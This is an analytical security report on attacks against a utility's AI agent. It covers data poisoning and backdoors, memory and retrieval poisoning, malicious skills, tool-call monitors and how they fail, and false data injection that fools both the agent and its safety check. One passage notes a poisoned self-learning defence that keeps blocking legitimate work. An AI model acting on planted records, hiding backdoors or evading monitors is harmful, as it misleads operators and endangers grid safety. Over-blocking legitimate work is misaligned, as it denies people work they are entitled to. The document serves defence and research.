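Pretraining is mostly out of reach for someone inside an ordinary organisation, because another company did it, often long before. An outsider can attack it through the public web. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes two methods. Some training sets are lists of links, and an attacker can buy expired web addresses on the list and put new content there, which the agencies say can cost as little as $60. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot captures the edit before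 anyone reverses it.

Both methods affect every organisation that uses the resulting model, so they suit an attacker who wants a widespread weakness better than one who wants a single utility's agent to misjudge one substation. To target one utility, the attacker needs data that the utility itself uses for training, and there are three likely places to find it.

**Fine-tuning sets** are usually files that a small team prepares and stores. An intruder who phishes a member of that team can edit the files directly and insert complete examples that include tool calls. This access comes closest to the control that attackers have in the experiments.

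To corrupt feedback records, the intruder needs only the account of a user whose ratings or corrections the company collects. Users have changed a model this way before, though without a backdoor. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016 whose behaviour users rapidly redirected by talking to it.

Some companies record what an agent did on successful jobs and train its successor on the records. If the agent read a false maintenance note and a dispatcher approved the resulting work order, the record counts as a success. The false note can then influence the successor's weights, even if someone later corrects the note.

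An intruder who can only submit feedback is limited in what they can teach the agent. By correcting draft work orders, they can teach the distributor's agent to choose a lower priority, but they can't easily teach it to upload a password. They are also limited in how many examples they can submit. Suppose 15 dispatchers make 3,000 corrections in six months, or 200 each. An intruder who uses one dispatcher's account at its normal pace contributes 200 examples, well short of the 750 that Pallakonda and colleagues found necessary. To reach 750 in that time, the intruder would have to submit nearly four times the account's usual number, which a supervisor could notice.

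That threshold comes from one small model and a fairly complicated behaviour, though. A simple association may take fewer examples. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Wan and colleagues used as few as 100 poisoned examples to make an older model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Teaching an agent that repairs at a certain substation are unimportant is more like that than like teaching it to steal credentials. Two hundred corrections might be enough, but none of these experiments tested such a case.

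### The wait for the next training run

Poisoned training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it. At the distributor, training runs are about 182 days apart. If an intruder breaks in on a random day and the company finds them after 14 days, the median Mandiant reported for its 2025 investigations, the chance that a training run has happened in between is about 8%. If detection takes 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage, the chance is 67%.

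But the intruder doesn't have to be in the network when the training run happens. False corrections stay in the training set after the company removes the intruder, unless someone thinks to look for them. An incident team that resets passwords and rebuilds laptops may not know that dispatchers' corrections will be used in a training run four months later.

Some of the poisoned examples may be dropped before then, because engineers often remove near-duplicates, discard low-quality examples and train on only a sample of what remains. If the distributor uses half of its corrections, the intruder's 200 become about 100. The intruder usually can't see these steps and has to guess how many examples will get through.

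Because the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, a filter can be useful even if it misses most of them. In the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, removing 300 of 1,000 poisoned examples would have left 700, too few to implant the backdoor in any of their runs. A defender can't count on the same threshold, since it will differ for another model or a simpler behaviour.

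### Protecting the training set

The agencies' guidance covers this stage in some detail. NSA and its partners advise organisations to:

- keep a signed record of where data came from and every change to it, in a form that allows additions but no deletions;
- sign the original dataset cryptographically, and have each person who changes it sign the change;
- check the database's certificate at every training run, and stop the run and audit the data if the check fails;
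- clean and filter the data before each run, including fine-tuning;
- protect user feedback to the same standard as other training data.

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the data. If an intruder edits a signed fine-tuning file on a server, the file will fail the signature check. But the check does little against an intruder logged in as a dispatcher, because the system will accept the false corrections and sign them in the dispatcher's name.

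Provenance still helps in that case, but only once the company discovers that the account was stolen. If the record shows who made each correction and when, engineers can remove everything the account submitted after the break-in and train on the rest. Without that record, they have to discard the whole half-year's corrections or risk training on the intruder's. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on sabotage of AI models, recommends combining checks on the data with tamper-proof logs and programmes against insider threats, which are relevant here because an intruder with a dispatcher's login is effectively an insider.

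Human review before training can also miss the poisoned corrections. If a reviewer at the distributor reads 5% of the 3,000 corrections, the sample will contain about ten of the intruder's 200. Each one shows a dispatcher lowering the priority of a repair, as dispatchers do every day. Hershkovitz writes that automated screening also struggles when an attacker has designed the samples to look valid. The reviewer would do better to group the corrections by substation and by author, because 200 reductions at one site from one account look odd even if each seems reasonable on its own.

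Souly et al. and Pallakonda et al. both found that a larger clean dataset gave little or no protection against a fixed number of poisoned examples. This fits poorly with the advice of NSA and its partners, who suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poison so that the model "forgets" it, provided the poisoned examples are few. In Pallakonda et al.'s experiments, a clean majority also helped keep the backdoor from activating on ordinary requests. Extra clean data may still help against general inaccuracy, where false examples contradict true ones about the same thing, but it is a weak defence against a backdoor with its own trigger.

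The guidance also says slow changes in a model's performance usually reflect changes in the world, while abrupt ones suggest an attack. But a successful backdoor causes neither kind of change until its trigger appears.

### Looking for a backdoor after training

Ordinary tests are poorly suited to finding backdoors. Pallakonda and colleagues ran their models on 18 benchmarks covering knowledge, coding, tool use and safety. The larger poisoned models averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the original. Alignment benchmarks, which measure how well a model keeps to its developers' intentions, could not distinguish poisoned models from clean ones.

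The same researchers describe two methods that inspect the model and do work on their backdoor. One is to raise the randomness of the model's output, which makes it occasionally issue the malicious command without the trigger. At one such setting, a poisoned model did this on about 1.3% of ordinary requests. The defender needs the model's weights and some way to recognise a malicious command. An attacker can also make this method less effective with a further round of training with rewards, which roughly halved the rate of untriggered commands.

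The other method compares the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way. The researchers consider this practical for sites that distribute models but not for ordinary users. A company that fine-tunes its own agent has the original model and the training settings, but it also needs a dataset it knows to be clean. If the feedback data may have been poisoned, a signed copy of it from before the break-in would be the obvious choice.

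Finding the trigger itself is harder. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes testing a method on a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, which was close to the real trigger, but none of the phrases set off the backdoor. On another backdoored model, it identified the general style of the trigger, again without activating it. An investigator can use such results to decide where to look, but they don't prove what the model would do. Hershkovitz calls the available remedies for models that have already learned from poisoned data "immature and costly".

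A defender can instead watch what the agent does. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. A small, fast program sorts the calls by danger, and a language model then reads the conversation around the most dangerous ones and decides whether the user's request justifies them. On 10,007 calls, the monitor caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would trigger about 17 false alarms. All the malicious calls were the same command in different conversations, so the perfect score shows that the monitor catches that command consistently but is little evidence that it would catch other attacks.

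A monitor's effectiveness also depends on which data it examines. Zhang and Pei tested two filtering products, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, which check the documents an agent retrieves. Both let through about 99% of the attacker's replies when these contained only relevant information, and neither checked the outgoing request that carried the stolen data. The researchers propose three measures they have not tested: restricting which addresses an agent can contact, inspecting outgoing requests for encoded text, and preventing an agent from contacting arbitrary addresses after it reads private memory in the same run.

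All of these measures check for actions that are suspicious in themselves, such as an upload to an unknown server. The distributor's poisoned agent would open a ticket for a real transformer and mark it low priority. Opening tickets is its job, so a monitor couldn't detect the problem without information about the transformer's condition.

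## Corrupting the documents, memory and instructions an agent reads

The distributor may not retrain its agent for months, but the agent reads the company's maintenance notes every day. An intruder in the planner's account can affect the next work order by editing one of those notes, without changing the model's weights.

### How one false note reaches a work order

Suppose the intruder wants the company to neglect T7, an ageing transformer on the rural line. They add a note under the planner's name saying that a crew replaced T7 in the spring after complaints of flickering lights. Four things then have to happen for the plan to work.

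1. The false record has to get into the store. That is easy here, because the planner may edit maintenance notes. Agent memory is harder to reach, since the harness writes it and the attacker usually has to get the agent to save the record.
2. The store has to keep the record in a usable form. The maintenance system keeps notes word for word. Many memory systems instead have a language model pull out facts or write a summary, which can drop or change part of the text.
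3. The search has to return the record when a relevant job comes up.
4. The model has to act on it.

The third step depends on similarity. The search compares the query's list of numbers, $q$, with each passage's list, $d$, often by this formula:

$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The bottom line corrects for the size of the numbers in each list. A score near 1 means the two texts are about nearly the same thing, and a score near 0 means they have little in common.

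Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses three. If the agent's query about T7 and flickering lights becomes $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the false note becomes $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, both lists have size 1, so the score is $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0 \times 0 = 0.96$.

| Maintenance note | Similarity | Rank before the attack | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew tightened T7's connections after flicker complaints | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |
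| Crew replaced T7 in spring after flicker complaints (false) | 0.96 | none | 2 |
| Customer near T7 reports flickering | 0.80 | 2 | 3 |
| Oil sample from T7 shows overheating | 0.73 | 3 | 4 |
| Crew trimmed trees along the rural line | 0.48 | 4 | 5 |

The harness passes on the top three results. The false note is now one of them, and it displaces the oil sample, the only record that pointed to a failing transformer. The search can't prevent this because it scores notes on their subject, not their accuracy, so an accurate record of a replacement would have scored the same.

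The model then receives the three notes along with the rest of its input. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that a model processes its input as one run of text and can't reliably tell which source each part came from. The agent drafts a low-priority work order, which would be the right decision if the note were true.

### Planting a record and activating it later

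The false note has no effect until a job concerns T7. Matsuoka treats the implant and the trigger as separate, and they may come from different people at different times. A trigger may do nothing to an agent that lacks the implant, and deleting the triggering message leaves the implant in place. The intruder could plant the note in May and lose access to the planner's account in June, and a customer's genuine fault report could still activate the note in November. To avoid waiting, the intruder could report flickering lights themselves.

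Since the attack has several stages, its overall success rate is a product:

$$P(\text{attack}) = P(\text{write}) \times P(\text{retrieve} \mid \text{write}) \times P(\text{act} \mid \text{retrieve})$$

With invented rates of 0.9 for writing, 0.5 for retrieval and 0.7 for action, the whole attack succeeds in about 32% of trials ($0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.315$). Someone who read only the first figure would think the attack worked 90% of the time. Multiplying the rates is valid only if each later rate is measured on just the trials that passed the previous stage.

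That 32% is the chance for a single later job, and a stored record can affect many. If the record has an independent chance of affecting each of five relevant jobs, the probability that it affects at least one is $0.9 \times (1 - 0.65^5)$, or about 80%. The true figure would probably be lower, because a search that misses a record once will tend to miss it again for similar queries.

### The first attacks

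*AgentPoison* (2024), by Chen and colleagues, is the usual starting point for this research. It studies an attacker who can write directly into an agent's memory or document store. The researchers tested agents that drive a car, answer questions and work with health records. For the question-answering and health-record agents, they changed the answers in stored examples and added a trigger to the questions. This was effective, but checking the examples could reveal the wrong answers. For the driving agent, they took examples that already contained the action they wanted, such as stopping, and added only the trigger. This was harder to notice because each record still showed the original action, but the agent could come to associate the trigger with stopping.

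MINJA, an attack Dong and colleagues published in 2025, doesn't require direct access to the agent's memory store. The attacker talks to the agent as an ordinary user would and gets it to save misleading reasoning in its own records, but needs separate poisoned text for each target question.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, consider both attacks impractical because the attacker needs access to either the store or the agent, which would require the user's credentials. That objection is fair for an outsider, but an intruder who has phished an employee has those credentials, so the older attacks are more relevant here than the objection suggests.

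However, AgentPoison and MINJA may not work well on newer memory systems. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) retested both attacks on a personal assistant. AgentPoison succeeded in 72% of trials when the memory store kept text word for word. Its success rate fell to 31% with A-Mem, which summarises and tags what it saves, and to 2% with two other systems, LangMem and Mem0. MINJA's rate fell from 45% to 26% with A-Mem and 3% with the other two. The memory software often dropped the trigger as irrelevant, reworded it, or stored it separately from the harmful content.

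The comparison somewhat disadvantages AgentPoison, because the researchers had to adapt it to work through conversation. They were also presenting a rival attack. Their method writes the trigger and the false content as one connected statement and makes the trigger resemble a name, because summarising software tends to preserve names. It succeeded in 77% to 95% of trials across the three memory systems and three kinds of assistant, with one poisoned record among 2,000 ordinary ones.

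The distributor's maintenance notes get no such accidental protection, since the retrieval store holds exactly what the planner's account typed.

### Getting a false record into memory

Agent memory has several entrances. Dash and colleagues describe four:

- Someone tells the agent outright to remember something.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save whatever seems relevant.
- The harness summarises a long conversation to save space and keeps the summary.
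- The agent turns a finished job into a reusable procedure, or skill.

The researchers built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 test cases covering six classes of attack. One class contains an obvious command to remember something. Another contains a command that takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as "yes". A third repeats a claim until the summary includes it. The remaining three look like ordinary work: a plausible false fact, an invented record of an earlier success, and a task designed to become a harmful skill. The attacker has no account and can only place text in material the agent reads.

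Two open agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, used the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, in the tests. OpenClaw saved the harmful content in 34% of cases on average and Hermes in 67%. Hermes has looser rules about what to save, and it condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters, a limit an attacker can easily reach.

Torres and colleagues got much higher rates by sending emails and calendar invitations to an office assistant. They tried 16 scenarios on five memory systems, each with four models, after the assistant had built up records of a simulated working week. The systems stored about 98% of the attacks, since most save nearly everything that arrives. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform the content before saving it, stored less than 100%.

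The attack's success also depends heavily on which model chooses what to save. When Wang and colleagues attacked Hermes through its chat interface, the attack succeeded every time with three of the seven models, in 71% of trials with GPT-5.4 and in 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 followed the poisoned memory in 88% of trials in an earlier experiment, where separate memory software chose what to save and the model only answered questions. This suggests that Opus 4.6 usually avoids storing a false record but offers little protection once one is in memory. A company that uses a cheaper model to write memory may lose that protection without noticing.

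### What happens after storage

MPBench also measures how often a stored record influences the agent when a user later asks about a related subject. The published rates count only the cases in which the agent saved the record. Multiplying them by the first set of rates gives the success rate of the whole attack, which the table shows for each class.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: saved × used | OpenClaw: whole attack | Hermes: saved × used | Hermes: whole attack |
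|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3% × 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% × 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.9% × 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% × 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repeated claim | 45.1% × 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% × 69.9% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.3% × 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% × 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Invented precedent | 31.7% × 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% × 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Harmful skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% × 61.7% | 36.0% |

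On OpenClaw, the agent saved the conditional command nearly four times as often as the explicit one, but the two had almost equal success rates over the whole attack. Averaged over the classes, the attacks succeeded about 5% of the time on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. Much of the gap comes from the second stage, because Hermes loads its saved memory into the model's instructions at the start of each session, while OpenClaw reads memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

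The false note about T7 most resembles the plausible false fact, which has the lowest rate on OpenClaw and one of the two lowest on Hermes. But the intruder writes the note directly into the maintenance system, so the first percentage in each pair doesn't apply.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) examines how a single poisoned item affects an agent over a long series of tasks. The researchers assembled 155 sequences of up to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking and team chat. In the main experiments, they poisoned one tool result during the first task and then let the agent continue. They ran the same model, GPT-5.6-Luna, with five memory systems.

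In the shorter sequences, which stayed within one kind of work, four of the systems almost always stored at least part of the poison, but they differed in how often their searches returned it in later tasks. With A-MEM (the same system as A-Mem), the search returned the poison in 90% of later tasks and the agent acted on it in 23% of those, so it affected 21% of later tasks. With Graphiti, the agent acted on retrieved poison equally often, but the search returned it in only 33% of later tasks, so it affected 8%. Graphiti keeps a full account of each session, but its search returns only the relationships it has extracted between people and things, which can omit the poison.

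The share of later tasks affected can also understate the danger. With A-MEM, the poison influenced at least one later task in 46% of sequences. When the researchers had another model repeatedly revise the poison to suit each memory system, the share of affected tasks rose in all five systems, with the largest increase in Letta, from 15% to 46%.

A memory that already held many conversations was harder to poison. When the researchers gave the agent a history of around 50 ordinary conversations before longer, mixed sequences of tasks, the share of affected tasks fell to between 0% and 5%, because the poison competed with more entries in each search. With Letta, the poison affected none of the later tasks, but with Memora it still affected at least one task in 45% of sequences.

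In all five systems, false content also appeared in records that the agent wrote later. After the agent retrieved the false content and acted on it, the harness saved a record of the job that repeated it. The same could happen with the distributor's agent. Once it has drafted the work order for T7, its memory may contain a case record that describes T7 as new, and correcting the maintenance note won't remove that record. A search for everything the planner's account wrote won't find it, because the agent wrote it.

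### Records that look harmless one at a time

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of poison in *MemPoison*, which is separate from the attack of the same name by Wang and colleagues. The first is a single false record, the second is several harmless-looking records that mislead only in combination, and the third is a record that stays dormant except in a certain situation. The researchers tested ten models on 1,227 cases that people had checked. Without a defence, the agent gave the attacker's intended response in 55% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Checking new records for consistency before saving them made attacks with a single false record succeed much less often, but it didn't reliably stop the other two kinds.

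An intruder at the distributor could split the false note about T7 in two. One note would say that crews put a blue tag on every transformer they replaced this spring. The other would mention, in a list of site details, that T7 has a blue tag. A person who approves each note separately would have little reason to object to either.

Gao and colleagues measure this kind of influence by removing records and running the agent again:

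$$\Delta_i = d(r, r_{-i}) \qquad \Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - d(r, r_{-ij})$$

Here $r$ is the agent's response with all the retrieved records, $r_{-i}$ is its response without record $i$, and $r_{-ij}$ is its response without records $i$ and $j$. The function $d$ measures how different two responses are, with 0 for no change. Suppose the agent lowers T7's priority only if it reads both blue-tag notes, and $d$ is 1 when the priority changes. Removing either note or both changes the priority, so $\Omega = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$. If one false note causes the change by itself and the other record is irrelevant, $\Omega = 1 + 0 - 1 = 0$. A positive value therefore suggests that the records affect the response in combination.

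To test each retrieved note and each pair of notes, the method needs six extra runs of the agent for three notes and 55 for ten. It also measures a note's influence rather than its truth, and the genuine oil sample would change the priority too. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses a similar idea for defence and tries to measure how much each retrieved memory contributes while the agent is working.

Delayed effects also make these attacks harder to detect in testing. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes work with Hadis Karimipour at the University of Calgary on 2,614 simulated sequences of agent activity. They studied four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Backdoor triggering and slow drift could get past tests that judged each step separately, because their effects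 appeared only in later interactions. The article gives no success rates, so it can't be used to estimate how often such attacks work.

### Why the results differ so much

The studies count different events, and this accounts for much of the spread.

| Study | What counts as success | Result without a dedicated defence |
|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | The agent saves the record and uses it in one related follow-up | About 5% on OpenClaw, 43% on Hermes |
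| Torres and colleagues | The stored record changes the agent's behaviour on a matching request | About 60% |
| Wang and colleagues | The answer follows the false record when the question contains the trigger | 77% to 95% |
| Gao and colleagues | The response matches the attacker's intended one | 55% to 67% |
| Yang and colleagues | The attacker's aim appears in a later task, as a share of all later tasks | 8% to 21% in short sequences, 0% to 5% after a long history |

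The high figures come from tests in which the later request was designed to trigger the poisoned data. Wang and colleagues put the trigger in the question, and Torres and colleagues chose a harmless request that matched the planted record. Yang and colleagues instead counted every later task, including many that had little to do with the attack. Torres and colleagues also say they measured activation after retrieval. If their 60% leaves out trials in which the search missed the record, the whole attack succeeded less often than that.

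Results differ on whether selective memory protects an agent. Wang and colleagues found that it defeated older attacks, while Torres and colleagues got nearly all of theirs stored, even though one of their systems was Mem0, which had blocked AgentPoison almost completely. The wording of the attacks probably explains the difference. A summariser discards the odd-looking trigger that AgentPoison attaches to unrelated content, but it is supposed to keep information like a changed contact address in an email.

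For a utility, the figures that cover every later task are probably the best guide to random damage, since most of the agent's jobs will have nothing to do with T7. The high figures apply more closely to an intruder who has studied the agent and can trigger the planted note by filing a fault report.

### Altered instructions and extensions

The harness loads standing instructions and tool descriptions automatically, without a search, so a malicious rule placed there skips the retrieval stage. In the invented example, malicious text passed that stage half the time, so skipping it doubles the attacker's chances.

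In July 2025, an attacker inserted a destructive prompt into an official release of Amazon's Q extension, which adds a coding agent to a programmer's editor. The prompt instructed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said a syntax error had kept the prompt from running and that it had changed no customer's systems. The customers' own precautions had little to do with that outcome, because they had installed a genuine update from a supplier they trusted and the attacker didn't have to enter their networks.

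Attackers can also reach an agent through skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, that people share online. An agent loads a skill when a job seems to call for it. Researchers who examined 98,380 skills confirmed that 157 of them, or about 0.16%, were malicious. The risk grows because organisations install more than one. A company that chose 50 of those skills at random would have about an 8% chance of getting at least one confirmed malicious skill. Choosing carefully would lower that risk, but it would be higher if the researchers missed any malicious skills.

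Agents that write their own skills can also build harmful steps into them. According to Dash and colleagues, when Hermes revises a skill, it treats every step that ran without an error as validated. A harmful step that causes no error can therefore become a permanent part of the skill, with later steps built around it.

The attacker can also use the planner's account to rewrite the distributor's shared repair procedures. If the attacker changed one to classify flickering on rural lines as a minor fault, the agent would read the change as company policy. A false procedure could affect every rural line, not just the one transformer affected by the false note.

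In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were trying to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memory. A link on a web page, such as a button that offers to summarise the page, opens the assistant with a prefilled request that includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The attempts may not have succeeded, and their aim was marketing rather than sabotage. But they came from ordinary businesses, so the technique evidently doesn't take unusual skill.

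ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports that the security company Forcepoint built a more harmful version as a demonstration. Hidden text on a web page caused a travel assistant to store a fake booking provider in its memory, and the assistant recommended that provider in a later session.

### Defending the store, and what it costs

Filters that look for injected commands miss many attacks that aren't worded as commands. Dash and colleagues tested four such filters on their attacks. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of the attacks that contained explicit commands but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or experience. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help. When Torres and colleagues asked a GPT model to look for prompt injection, it caught 85% of attacks worded as orders and 6% of those worded as polite statements.

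A stricter approach is to decide what the store may accept. Torres and colleagues built a defence called AM-Sentry with three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a language model gives each new record four scores between 0 and 1, and a program combines them:

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r \qquad V = t \times (1 - o)$$

Here $u$ is how useful the record seems, $r$ is how reliable it seems, $t$ is how much it resembles an instruction, and $o$ is how well the system can identify and trust its origin. The program saves the record only if $U$ is above 0.4 and $V$ is below 0.6. An instruction in an untrusted email has $t = 1$ and $o = 0.2$, so $V = 0.8$ and the program rejects it. The false note about T7 is phrased as a statement of fact, so $t = 0$ and $V = 0$ no matter who wrote it. A maintenance note from a planner also looks useful and reliable, so the program accepts it.

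The strictest level also checks whether a record contradicts others, whether anyone can verify it and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. It cut the share of malicious records entering memory to about 15% with three of the four models. The fourth, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, had trouble with the format and let in 77%. A second check, which screens records as the agent retrieves them, cut the attack's overall success rate to below 12% with the first three models and to 20% with Llama.

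In a test of recall and office tasks on A-Mem, the models that did worse lost only 0.01 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 score that compares answers with a reference. But Llama also blocked many legitimate records. The attackers in these trials didn't know about the defence, and the researchers chose the weights in the formulas by intuition, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

Other filters reduce the agent's accuracy more. Wang and colleagues tried discarding text to which a language model assigns a low probability, since artificial triggers often look odd. At its strictest setting, this filter cut their attack's success rate to 40% but reduced the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions to 71%, compared with 86% at the loosest setting. Such a filter would probably discard maintenance notes because of their abbreviations and part numbers.

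Forcepoint proposes scoring each memory for risk, then either rejecting the riskiest ones, quarantining them, asking the user to confirm them or marking them as untrusted. It has published no success rates for this. If the distributor's agent saves 60 records a day and a person spends two minutes on each, confirming them takes two hours a day, and the reviewer will be tempted to approve records without reading them. Quarantine is quicker, but the agent has to work without the record while it is held.

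Attackers can also target a defence that writes its own rules. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attacker who exposes such a defence to a genuine attack, without ever editing its memory. The defence then stores a rule that keeps blocking that attack but also persistently stops the agent from doing some of its legitimate work. At a utility, an agent that refuses to open urgent tickets could be as harmful as one that gives them low priority.

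Source labels are easier to add and only slightly reduce the agent's usefulness. Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from, so that the harness can give less weight to outside material or set it aside. They also recommend keeping trusted and untrusted content separate in summaries, because a label is useless once a summary merges an outsider's claim with an employee's. But as with signatures on training data, nobody can use a label to identify the false note until somebody discovers the phishing.

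The distributor would do better to compare the note with a record that the planner can't edit. A real replacement leaves a serial number in the equipment register and one fewer transformer in the warehouse. The harness could require the note to match these records before the agent treats any transformer as new. Paperwork sometimes arrives late, so crews would occasionally visit a transformer that had been replaced the week before.

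## Falsifying the measurements and logs an agent acts on

The distributor could also check the note about T7 against the transformer's measurements, since a new transformer shouldn't be overheating. But an intruder who can change those measurements can make T7 look healthy without editing any documents. A filter that looks for malicious text wouldn't catch a false temperature, because it's just a number.

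The planner's account can't alter those measurements, but software logs are much easier to reach, because many programs record text that strangers send them.

### How a control room tests its readings

Grid operators have long had to deal with bad readings, mostly because meters fail. A control centre has more meters than it strictly needs, so it can calculate the condition of the network that best fits all the readings, which engineers call state estimation, and then look for readings that don't fit. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can get past this test. They first published the result in 2009, using a simplified, linear model of the grid:

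$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $z$ is the list of meter readings, $x$ is the state of the network, and $e$ is the meters' ordinary errors. In this model, the state is one number for each point where lines meet: the voltage angle, which describes the timing of the alternating voltage there. The matrix $H$ converts a state into the readings that perfect meters would give. It depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. The control centre estimates the state with this formula, in which $W$ gives more weight to more accurate meters:

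$$\hat{x} = (H^\top W H)^{-1} H^\top W z$$

It then compares the actual readings with the ones this estimate implies. The difference is the residual, and the control centre raises an alarm if its overall size exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert > \tau$$

Suppose an attacker adds $Hc$ to the readings, where $c$ is any change in the state. The meters now show exactly what they would show if the state had really changed by $c$. The estimate moves to $\hat{x} + c$, and the residual stays the same:

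$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

If the true readings passed the test, the false ones pass too.

Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the same quantity, whose true value is 10. $H$ is a column of three 1s, the best estimate is the average reading, and the threshold is 1.

| What the attacker does | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Overall size | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
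| Raises one reading by 3 | 13, 10, 10 | 11 | 2, −1, −1 | 2.45 | Yes |
| Raises all three by 3 | 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | No |
| Raises two by 3; the third meter is protected | 13, 13, 10 | 12 | 1, 1, −2 | 2.45 | Yes |
| Raises two by 1.2; the third meter is protected | 11.2, 11.2, 10 | 10.8 | 0.4, 0.4, −0.8 | 0.98 | No |

Protecting one meter is enough for the large falsification to trigger the alarm again. But the protected meter, the only correct one, then has the largest residual. Some older procedures discard the reading with the largest residual, which here would leave only the two false ones, so the operator has to know which meter to trust. In the last row, an attacker can still shift the estimate a little by staying within the error the test tolerates, an attack that Liu and colleagues also analyse.

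A real network needs many more protected meters. Liu and colleagues prove that with $m$ meters and $n$ unknowns, an attacker who controls more than $m - n$ meters can always falsify readings without being detected, so the defender has to protect at least $n$ meters. For a standard test network with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, that means protecting about 300. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that it is necessary and sufficient to protect a "basic" set of measurements, the smallest set from which the operator can work out the whole state. Deng, Xiao and Lu (2015), in *Defending Against False Data Injection Attacks on Power System State Estimation*, object that no meter is completely safe, and that an attacker's chance of compromising one depends on how much the defender spends on it.

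### What the attack demands

The attacker has to know $H$, which changes whenever crews take a line out for maintenance or equipment fails. Normally only the control centre has the current version. The attacker also has to tamper with meters, many of which are inside guarded substations, or change the readings on their way to the control centre. But in simulations of the 300-node network, falsifying the readings from 10 meters was usually enough to put a chosen error into one part of the estimate.

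Liu and colleagues add that experienced operators might notice something odd, and that the linear model is less accurate for large grids, which also offers some protection. Operators are less likely to notice if an agent interprets the estimate and they see only its recommendation.

*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2026) studies a less-informed attacker, who has no internal model of the grid, can write to only some of the sensors, and relies on a learned approximation of how power flows. The readings this attacker changes must still agree with the ones they can't reach, and the falsifications that are hardest to detect tend to have less effect.

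### When the agent and its safety check read the same false data

Solar installations can be easier for attackers to reach than substations, because their readings often travel through the manufacturers' internet services. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) cites a 2025 study that found 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three large vendors. Xia simulated a distribution network with 26 solar installations and an agent that decides whether they may export more power. Exporting too much pushes the voltage above its limit.

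A common safeguard is a separate program that simulates each action the agent proposes and blocks it if the predicted voltage is too high. The program contains no language model, so prompt injection doesn't affect it, but it uses the same state estimate as the agent. When Xia falsified the solar readings, the program approved 95% of the unsafe requests, even with a residual test in place. It would have rejected 99% of the same requests without the attack. In the median case, the largest change to any reported voltage was about half a percent.

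The residual test did poorly because few other meters measured the same quantities as the solar meters. In the example with three meters, raising one reading by 3 left a residual of 2 at that meter, or two-thirds of the change. For the solar power readings in Xia's network, the median residual was 1% of the change.

| Safeguard | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected with no attack |
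|---|---|---|
| Simulation and residual test | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| A second reading from the same solar data service | 94% | 3% |
| Four independent smart meters and a small trial | 3% | 22% |

The last safeguard reads four customers' smart meters at the points where the action should raise the voltage most. The attacker can't alter these meters. The safeguard adds the predicted rise to each reading and rejects the request if any total exceeds the limit. If the request passes, the program applies part of it and checks that the voltage responds as predicted. All the safe requests in the test were within 1% of the limit, so the safeguard would reject far fewer safe requests in ordinary operation.

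How the program uses the independent readings also matters. When Xia fed the same four readings into the state estimate, unsafe approvals were 32%, versus 8% for the direct check at a comparable setting. The estimate blended the true readings with the false ones, while the direct check allowed a true reading to override them.

An attack designed for the new safeguard got 87% of unsafe requests through. The program predicted the voltage rise partly from each installation's reported output, so a false report could make a large increase look small. Xia fixed this by using the operator's own settings instead of the reported output. The most successful remaining attack then got 20% of unsafe requests through.

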